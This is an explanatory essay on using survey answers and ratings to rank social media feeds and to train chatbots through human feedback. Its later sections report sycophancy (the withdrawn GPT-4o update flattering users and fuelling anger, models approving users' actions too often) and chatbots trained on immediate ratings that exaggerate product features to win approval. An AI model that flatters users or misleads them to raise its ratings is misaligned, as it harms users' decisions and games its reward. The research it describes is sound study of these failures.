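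In all these cases, the people who built the system also reported how well it worked. Companies have more reason to publish a success than a failure, and Bakhshi and colleagues could not share their data or code because both are proprietary. They acknowledge that a 14-day test can't establish a ranking's long-term value to users.

### What YouTube and Pinterest disclose

YouTube's recommendation system is meant to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. The star ratings serve the second goal, and when a viewer gives one or two stars, YouTube also asks why. The jam and poster experiments support asking for the rating before the reasons.

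The model that predicts the missing ratings was a neural network, according to a 2019 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. YouTube's *Recommendations* lists satisfaction surveys alongside viewing, likes, dislikes and subscriptions as information that helps the system meet viewers' needs. The list doesn't show how much viewers' star ratings count.

Pinterest's *A better internet is possible* explains that the company prioritises "inspired actions", such as saving a picture to act on later, instead of relying on views alone. Pinterest calls saves explicit signals, but a save is a recorded action and therefore still engagement. It may be a better guide than a view, since a person who saves a recipe probably means to cook it, but nobody has asked that person whether the recipe was any good.

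Pinterest has also worked on alternatives to engagement. Two of its employees co-wrote the workshop paper, which recommends wider use of item-level surveys. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, the company later produced a field guide to non-engagement signals with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, which covers topics including emotional well-being and retention.

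### Random surveys and user controls

People can also tell a platform what they want without a survey, by muting a word, choosing topics or tapping "not interested". YouTube lists surveys and controls together as ways for viewers to shape their recommendations, but the two produce different kinds of data.

| | Random survey | User control |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to respond | The platform chooses the moment | The user does |
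| Who is missing | People who ignore the question | Nearly everyone, on most platforms |
| Effect on the person's own feed | Usually small and indirect | Direct |
| Main risk | Nonresponse bias | A few active or strategic users dominate |

Rosa's survey answer is one of tens of thousands that train the model, so it probably has little effect on her own feed. If she taps "not interested", she can expect to see fewer bicycle videos. Controls like this one are therefore better for carrying out one person's request, while surveys are better for learning what users in general think.

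Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are content with their feeds. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were similar, about a third of people would have kept whichever setting they were given. They may not have cared or may never have noticed the option.

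Design also affects how often people use a control. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by, for example, prompting people or putting the control on every item. Stray told Hendrix that the small X on Facebook and Instagram posts, which removes a post from the feed, gets more use than other controls because it is always visible. He regards it as an easy substitute for asking people what they think of a post.

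Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from users' negative reactions, although these were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones in a 2022 analysis. Adding the model to the ranking improved answers to the "worth your time" survey by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts by 8% to 10%. Using surveys to check a model trained on user controls is more convincing than checking a survey model against its own survey.

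Controls are easier to abuse than random surveys, because members of an organised group can all report the same post, but they would have to wait for a survey question to appear. Some platforms limit how much any one person's feedback counts, or give users trust scores.

### Why retention is the usual test

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue a goal. The company has overall targets, such as daily users or revenue, and teams have targets for the next six to twelve months. Engineers decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week test, and the ranking formula has objectives for each item. A platform can include predicted survey answers in the formula while basing its goals at every other level on how often people visit.

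Retention is a business outcome. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study of Pinterest users, calls it critical because sustained use typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. A platform that judges survey questions by retention will keep those that bring people back and may drop others that measure something users care about more. In the study by Bakhshi and colleagues, "worth your time" did not improve the forecast of next-day visits. That is a reason to reject the question for predicting visits, but not for finding out whether people spent their time well.

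Stray reasonably defends retention on the grounds that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this, since people in it stop opening an app that leaves them worse off. But they keep opening a feed whether its net value is 1 or 8, so retention doesn't show how much they benefit. People may also return because their friends are there, or out of a habit they wish they didn't have. Conversely, Rosa might approve of a feed that taught her to fix her bicycle, even if she then had no reason to visit the next day.

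A platform could judge its ranking by asking people how satisfied they are with the whole service. Workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes move these answers too little to detect. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 157,000 answers in each of two groups, whereas the platform can count everyone's visits without a survey. This helps explain why platforms so often judge changes by retention, though retention may not reflect what people endorse.

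Outside researchers can run some of these tests without the platform's cooperation. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain how to do so with a browser extension that reorders a person's real feed and inserts survey questions into it. They used the method on X with 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 American election. Researchers could use it to rank one group's feed by predicted survey answers, then ask people questions that the model had not been trained on. The extension can easily move posts down, but it can usually rank only posts that the platform has already selected. If the platform selects posts for engagement, a ranking based on survey answers can include little else.

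## What changes when self-reports are the ranking target

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came close to running such a test on Twitter. They rebuilt people's feeds from their survey answers, but they used the actual answers instead of predicted ones, and nobody scrolled through the rebuilt feeds.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

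Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, as a chronological feed would show them. Some people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

Participants then answered questions about every tweet from the two feeds, which were mixed in random order. They said how angry, anxious, happy or sad the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets, answering yes, no or indifferent.

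Twitter's ranking favoured angry and hostile tweets. Of the political tweets it selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 44% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 37%. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had GPT-4 judge the tweets instead.

| | Chronological feed | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
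| All tweets: not wanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: not wanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

People were slightly more satisfied with Twitter's selection overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but less satisfied with its political tweets (by 0.18). In Twitter's own experiments, this ranking had increased the time people spent on the site, so the extra time brought little extra satisfaction. People still wanted more than half of the political tweets it chose, so the audit doesn't show that they disliked their feeds.

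It also doesn't isolate the effect of engagement. The newsletter Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting Elon Musk's tweets, which he denied. His tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) gives the broader pattern some independent support. It covered tweets from January and February 2023 and also found that the ranking favoured emotional tweets.

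### A feed built from people's answers

To see what a feed based on stated preferences might look like, Milli and colleagues pooled each person's tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. They had not planned this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

The table compares both rankings with the chronological feed, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant.

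| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Partisanship | 0.244 | 0.042 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.236 | 0.045 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.266 | 0.095 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.119 | 0.439 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.081 | 0.094 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.171 | −0.099 |
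| Wanted tweets like these | 0.065 | 1.105 |

The rebuilt feed was much less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but slightly more so than the chronological feed, partly because about half of the pool came from Twitter's ranking. Ten tweets drawn at random from the pool would have scored about 0.24 for anger and 0.12 for hostility, roughly halfway between the two original feeds. The rebuilt feed scored less than half that on both, so people's answers did filter out angry tweets. For feelings about the other side, a random draw would have scored about −0.09, so the answers seem to have made no difference.

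The large gain in the last row is partly circular, because the study used the same answers to choose the tweets and to score the feed. If someone tapped "yes" by mistake, the tweet entered the feed and counted as a success. A working system would have to predict the answers, and its gain would be much smaller.

The analysis is also a weak test of ranking people's favourites. People wanted about 63% of the tweets, or roughly eleven in each person's pool, so many wanted more tweets than the ten places could hold. For them, the rebuilt feed left out everything they didn't want and chose at random from the rest.

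### More agreement with the user

The rebuilt feed was less hostile than Twitter's ranking mostly because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 34% of political tweets in Twitter's ranking and 33% in the rebuilt feed. The rebuilt feed also had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's side and the smallest share from the other side. By contrast, Twitter's ranking had doubled the right-leaning share of the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%.

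People may have rejected these tweets because they disagreed with them or because the tweets were unpleasant. Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but the pool may have contained few of them. About 77% of participants leaned left, and all were online survey workers, so other users might have chosen differently.

Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. The results may differ because people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex, but their own political side on purpose. If so, asking people what they want would correct the racial or religious bias and preserve the political one.

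In another version, the researchers avoided much of the problem by subtracting half a point from any tweet that was hostile to the other side. A hostile tweet that someone wanted (0.5) still ranked above a harmless one they were indifferent to (0), so the penalty only affected the order of tweets with the same answer. People were just as satisfied, while attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political tweets. Overall hostility fell to 0.252 standard deviations below its level in the chronological feed.

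This worked because so many tweets had tied on approval. A system that predicts approval to three decimal places would produce few exact ties, so its engineers would have to decide how much approval to give up for a less hostile feed.

### How selection exploits error

A ranking system shows people the items with the highest predicted answers. A prediction can be high because people like the item or because the model overestimates how much they like it. Both reasons usually apply to the top items, so people tend to like them less than their scores suggest.

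Suppose predictions and real answers follow bell curves, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Then:

Average gain in real answers = average gain in predictions × correlation

The top 1% of items by predicted answer have predictions that average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which would put the actual answers for these items only 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. If answers have a correlation of 0.5 with reflective endorsement, and the errors at the two steps are independent, endorsement of these items is about 0.27 standard deviations above the mean.

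| Items selected | Prediction | Real answer | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Stricter selection still helps in this model, but most of the apparent gain is lost in two steps. First, people's real answers fall short of the predicted ones. A platform can discover this by comparing the two, and can adjust its predictions to match. Second, people's answers overstate what they would endorse on reflection, which the platform doesn't observe, so it can't discover this loss in the same way.

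Without the assumption of independent errors, correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 are compatible with any correlation between predictions and endorsement from −0.75 to 0.95. The assumption would fail if, for example, the model learned to recognise a confident tone that raises people's ratings but is unrelated to whether the advice is good.

The average correlation can also be misleading about the highest-ranked items. Suppose a platform has 9,900 ordinary videos, for which answers and endorsement have a correlation of 0.5, and 100 videos about miracle cures. Viewers rate these 100 videos four standard deviations above average straight after watching, but on reflection would place them two below. The correlation across all 10,000 videos is still about 0.38, but if the platform selects the 1% with the best answers, it will show almost nothing but miracle cures. If it had only ordinary videos, selecting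 the top 1% would have raised endorsement by 1.33 standard deviations.

A random survey taken before the platform started ranking by the answers would include few of these videos. To find the problem, the platform would have to look separately at the items its new ranking promotes and ask people about them again later.

### Creators, users and the company respond

The example holds the number of miracle-cure videos fixed, but creators have a reason to make more of them once they reach more people. Something similar happened after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to encourage interaction between friends and family. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal (2021) reviewed, company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. These posts attracted the comments and reactions that the new ranking rewarded.

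Another response to ranking is to copy popular material. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2019 Facebook analysis of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. The analysis found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of these pages and groups and mostly reposted material that had already attracted high engagement.

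Both cases involve engagement, and there is no equally good public evidence of creators adapting to surveys. Surveys may be harder to adapt to, because creators can count their comments but usually can't see their survey scores. They can still see which of their videos spread. If the platform asks whether a video was worth people's time, a confident health tip can get a good rating right after viewing even if the tip doesn't work.

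Users may also exaggerate if their answers affect what they are shown. The participants in the Twitter audit had no reason to, because their answers didn't affect their feeds. Suppose a platform ranks a video by the average of three ratings. Two people give it two stars, and Lena thinks it deserves four. The average is 2.67 if she says four but 3 if she says five, so she has a reason to say five. If the platform used the middle rating instead, the result would be two stars either way and she would gain nothing by exaggerating, but the ranking would also ignore how much she liked the video.

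When someone's answers are used to rank their own feed, a strategic answer can be more useful than a literal one. A person who enjoyed a cat video may tap "not interested" because they expect any sign of interest to fill their feed with more. They have misreported their enjoyment but accurately said what they want the system to do. A model that combines their answer with other people's literal answers will get one or the other wrong.

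The company can also weaken the target by keeping the question that best predicts retention, because the survey may then add little to what behaviour already shows. The chosen question will also tend to look better than it is, for the same reason that the top videos do. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had found at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, but that other survey models did not, depending on the wording and on how the platform defined retention.

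### Changing the preferences being measured

A platform can also improve its survey results by changing what people like. Suppose a service has few good chess videos but thousands of good football clips. Omar likes chess and gives the chess videos 3.5 stars on average. After months of seeing football clips in his feed, he becomes a fan and honestly gives them 4.5, which raises his average rating by a full star.

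In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that such changes are hard to interpret when a system keeps learning from its users. The system may have learned what Omar likes, he may have changed on his own, or the system may have taught him to behave in ways that raise its score. They add that a recommender can predict people better if it makes them more predictable, which other researchers have demonstrated in simulations.

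Simulations show that a recommender system can change users in ways that make its predictions more accurate, but they don't measure how often this happens. The experiment that moved X users to an algorithmic feed found that their political opinions changed. This shows that feeds can influence people, but not that the system changed their opinions in order to improve its predictions. Training a system only to get a good rating for the next video doesn't reward it for planning to change a user's tastes, though it may still change them. The incentive is stronger if the target is the user's average rating over a year.

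Researchers have proposed several ways to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences. One is to serve people according to the preferences they would have had if they had never used the system. Another is to penalise the system for "unnatural" changes, meaning those that would not have happened under random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin object that these methods ignore whether the person welcomes the change. For example, someone may be delighted to have discovered football through recommendations, but a rule that protected their old tastes would have prevented this.

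They therefore want systems to learn people's meta-preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. Ashton and Franklin also distinguish two related kinds of preference:

- **Preferences about future tastes.** One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that never suggested a mushroom recipe would match his current taste and keep him stuck with it.
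- **Preferences about how tastes change.** People generally approve of changing through learning or experience that they chose. They may object to the same change if a company brought it about without asking.

A recommender could show people a warning before an item likely to change their preferences, much as film classifications do for content. It could also show them what it has inferred, such as a love of 1970s musicals, so that they could confirm this or explain that they had watched a few for another reason.

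To warn users, the system would have to predict how a video will change them, and a single video may have almost no effect even when a thousand have a large one. Meta-preferences learned by asking users are also self-reports, so they have the usual errors. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but accept that a recommender might change them too. If Omar's feed made him a football fan and glad to be one, his answer now could not show whether he would have agreed to the change beforehand. A platform could ask new users what they hope to get from the service, then show them their answers a year later.

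### Good for the viewer, good for the world

Even if a person's approval is stable, informed and entirely their own, it reflects only the effect on them. If a false rumour about a restaurant amuses a thousand viewers, a survey may record their satisfaction but miss the harm to the owner, who loses customers and isn't surveyed. The Twitter audit suggests a political version of this problem, since readers were much more willing to keep attacks on the other side than attacks on their own.

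Facebook's "good for the world" survey asked users directly about wider effects, by having them rate posts as good or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad for the world. An internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern especially among the 1% to 2% of posts with the widest reach.

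Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and tested a ranking that demoted them. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first but did not reduce visits or time spent, and the company approved it. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

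The fall in visits doesn't show whether users were worse off, because they may have missed posts they enjoyed or seen fewer posts that provoked them into coming back. The tests show that a survey can influence a ranking and that retention limits how much influence it has.

Users' answers about whether a post is good or bad for the world need more caution than their reports of enjoyment. A viewer knows better than anyone whether a post amused them, but has no such advantage in judging whether it will persuade a stranger to refuse a vaccine. Supporters of a party may also call any effective post by its opponents bad for the world. If most users belong to one group, ranking by the average answer could suppress posts that matter to a smaller group, such as a protest against the majority.

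One way to reduce this risk is to look for agreement between people who usually disagree. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that politically diverse users engaged with tended to be of much higher quality than comments popular with one side. A platform could apply the same idea to surveys by promoting posts that both left-leaning and right-leaning users call good for the world. However, this could favour bland posts, and a true but unwelcome report might not be promoted.

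A harmless-sounding question can also help a company justify a controversial demotion, because it can then say that users asked for the change.

### How much weight self-reports should have

In February 2018, Facebook almost entirely switched off its ranking for 0.05% of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), which describes a leaked internal report, says that engagement fell sharply and people hid 50% more posts. Supporters of engagement can cite this result because people who hide a post are saying directly that they didn't want it, so users' own feedback favoured the ranked feed. Facebook also made more money from the unranked feed as people scrolled, so the ranking that users seemed to prefer was not the most profitable in the short term.

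Chronological feeds can also contain worse material. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the 2020 experiment, roughly chronological feeds raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual rankings also included measures of quality, so this result is a good argument against having no ranking, but it doesn't support ranking by engagement alone.

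Cunningham and colleagues favour using surveys and quality measures alongside engagement. Part of the case is statistical, because when signals have different errors, combining them can cancel some of the error. Suppose two signals each correlate at 0.30 with what people would endorse. An equal mixture correlates at 0.39 with endorsement if the signals correlate at 0.2 with each other, but at only 0.31 if they correlate at 0.9. Adding a survey therefore helps most when it measures something that clicks don't.

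The effects on engagement can also reverse over time. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A company that judged these changes by a short test would have kept the wrong version, even commercially.

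Combining signals also makes a ranking harder to exploit, since a creator needs clicks, good ratings and a high quality score. But someone has to set the weights, and a large enough score on one signal can outweigh a poor score on another. Suppose a platform subtracts a post's predicted harm from its predicted approval. The restaurant rumour has a predicted approval of 0.9 and a predicted harm of 0.3, so it scores 0.6 and ranks above a harmless recipe that scores 0.5. A funnier rumour with higher predicted approval could have a higher predicted harm and still rank above the recipe.

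This is the argument for limits that no user preference can override. If the platform excludes every post with a predicted harm above 0.2, the rumour stays excluded however much viewers enjoy it. Such a limit is easiest to defend when the harm falls on people who didn't choose the post and can't answer the survey about it.

Limits needn't make a feed less enjoyable. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed and one that demoted very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform. Demoting posts is milder than imposing an absolute limit, but the designers still set the rule without asking each user to approve it.

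The difficulty is deciding who sets a limit and how to measure the harm. Facebook had a model to demote "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves, but used it only on groups and not on pages. People with knowledge of the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had found it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, disputed this. He said the model could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that bad actors could reduce a page's reach by filling it with toxic comments. Users can therefore manipulate a limit that depends on their behavior, just as they can manipulate surveys and likes.

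## User ratings as a training target for chatbots

Training a chatbot on people's ratings changes its answers directly, whereas creators find out by trial and error what a feed's ranking rewards. If raters favour a certain kind of answer, for good reasons or bad, the chatbot will produce more of it.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. People can't rate every answer the chatbot produces during training, so the reward model predicts their judgments, much as other models predict survey answers for a feed.

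The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose Nadia walked out of her brother's wedding after an argument and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. Answer A tells her she did the right thing, and answer B suggests that she apologise. If A has a score of 1.4 and B has 0.4, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so 11.4 and 10.4 would give the same result. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.

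Because its training rewards high scores, the chatbot will learn to give answers like A almost every time, even if only 73% of raters prefer them, unless something else restrains it.

The formula assumes that a single scale explains all the choices, apart from random error. If raters prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by two to one, they should prefer A to C by six to one. Raters who judge one pair by accuracy and another by length may not follow this pattern. The formula also treats disagreement between raters as random error. If 60% of raters always want short answers and 40% always want long ones, the short answer scores 0.41 higher, the same as if every rater slightly preferred short answers.

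Wu points out that developers usually make the stronger assumption that which response is chosen doesn't depend on who rates the pair or how the question is presented. They therefore often collect only one judgement per pair. This is risky if people's judgements are unstable, as Keswani and colleagues found them to be for choices about kidney patients.

### Raters who missed a swap

Wu adapted the choice blindness experiments to this kind of rating. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public set of training data. After four of these comparisons, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

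The justifications suggest that some of these raters still remembered their choice. In 69 cases, the reasons fitted the answer they had originally picked, although a different one was on the screen. In 42 cases they fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either. Language models classified the reasons, with some manual checks.

Wu treats the result as a challenge to the idea that raters have stable preferences, but it is better evidence that raters can't be relied on to catch errors in how a platform records their choices. The swap came after the choice, when a platform would ordinarily have already recorded the label. Failing to notice the swap doesn't show that the label was wrong, because the rater may have forgotten which answer they chose. Wu cites a real recording error, a bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that changed the preferred answer in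 nearly half of the examples and went unnoticed for months.

Agreement between raters is more direct evidence about the labels. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more often than chance. The dataset's creators agreed with the raters' labels about 63% of the time. If every pair had one better answer, and both sides erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean each was wrong about 24% of the time. Wu's estimate of 10% to 15% noise in the labels therefore looks low, although some disagreements will reflect different tastes rather than mistakes.

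### Flipping the labels on purpose

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 pairs of answers after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved a small model's reward margin, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. For a larger model, halving the margin required reversing 32.6%. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model orders correctly, changed much less. The table gives results for the small model.

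| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Pairs whose order changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss a problem that affected one label in ten. But part of the drop in margin is expected, because the formula should give smaller margins when labels are noisy. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins only 68% of the comparisons and the margin falls to 0.75, but A still has the higher score. With unlimited data, random flipping would leave the order unchanged until half the labels were wrong. Real datasets are limited, which is one reason some pairs did change order.

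Wu also used the models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were flipped, and it disappeared at 50%, when the labels carried no information. Even at 50%, the model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the answers, so the test measures departure from that model, not from what people would endorse.

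Flipping 30% of the labels did much more damage when Wu chose the closest pairs, where raters are most likely to make mistakes. The small model then reversed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the clearest pairs. The closest-pair test exaggerates the effect of human uncertainty, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while someone who can't tell two answers apart will still pick the better one about half the time.

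The experimenter introduced all of these errors, so the 16.3% and 32.6% figures are about how reward models respond to bad labels, not how often people produce them. The 91% from the swap experiment can't be used to estimate that frequency either.

### Thumbs and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is usually called sycophancy, but Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use the word for several things, including agreeing with false claims, praising users too much and withholding criticism.

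OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

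An invented example shows how this could happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the predicted thumbs rating, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs rating makes up a fifth of the total, the honest answer ranks higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up two-fifths, the same scores put the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68.

The thumbs data was not the only possible cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's account was an early assessment and did not include a test that removed only the thumbs signal. It supports the claim that user ratings contributed to the problem, but not that they caused it alone.

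Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and gave more weight to the users' response. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

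### What flattery does to ratings and judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond when a chatbot takes their side. They first found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot.

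The table shows the estimated effect of the approving replies, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

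Participants rated the approving replies higher even though those replies made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly reduce its influence.

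Nobody could check who had been right in the real conflicts, so feeling more in the right wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the researchers assigned each person a chatbot at random, so its approval was not evidence about the conflict and should not have changed anyone's view of it. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so they can't separate the appeal of approval from a dislike of criticism.

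A smaller study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), included an unmodified chatbot for comparison. It used different instructions to create four versions of the same model: one that prioritized accuracy over agreement, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and one with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the version that prioritized accuracy still finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

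Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they gave the accurate version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified version. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the unmodified version. This may be because the unmodified version was already very agreeable, though with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. If ratings do level off, developers seeking higher ratings have a reason to make a blunt chatbot more agreeable, but not to keep adding flattery.

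The study found little sign that agreeable chatbots harmed people. People changed their opinions about equally often with each version. In a separate task, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's advice, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The opinion topics had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers to right ones.

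People may also have disliked how the accurate version disagreed, rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately. Cheng and colleagues did in one experiment, and found that approval had a significant effect on ratings of quality but a warm, human-like style did not. Tone is therefore a less likely explanation for their own results, though a warm style is not the same as tactful disagreement.

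Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are not convinced that sycophancy is always harmful, and are testing how people respond to different amounts of it. Encouragement can help someone who is about to abandon a sensible plan because of nerves, for example, but a high rating doesn't show whether the encouragement was deserved.

### Ratings after the outcome is known

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a television has an 8K screen, the customer will probably be pleased with the advice until the television arrives and they discover the error. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can therefore raise its score by making people too optimistic.

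In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on hindsight ratings, which people or models give after seeing an outcome. Their chatbots advised customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. For hindsight training, a language model simulated the purchase and, before the rating, revealed whether the product met the customer's needs. The chatbot's claims couldn't change that outcome, so exaggerating no longer helped its score.

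The researchers then tested two versions of a chatbot on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement. People rated the chatbot after deciding what, if anything, to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether their product was suitable. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable product cost $600 would score 0.75.

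| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the better one. On average, customers of the first version would have been better off buying nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the second version but not for the first.

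However, a language model provided the ratings in both kinds of training, so the experiment shows that training on immediate ratings can produce a misleading chatbot, but not how often training on real users' ratings would. The shopping was also imaginary, with an unusually clear test of success, whereas Nadia may never find out whether apologising would have repaired things with her brother. A simulation of his reaction would depend on assumptions about him.

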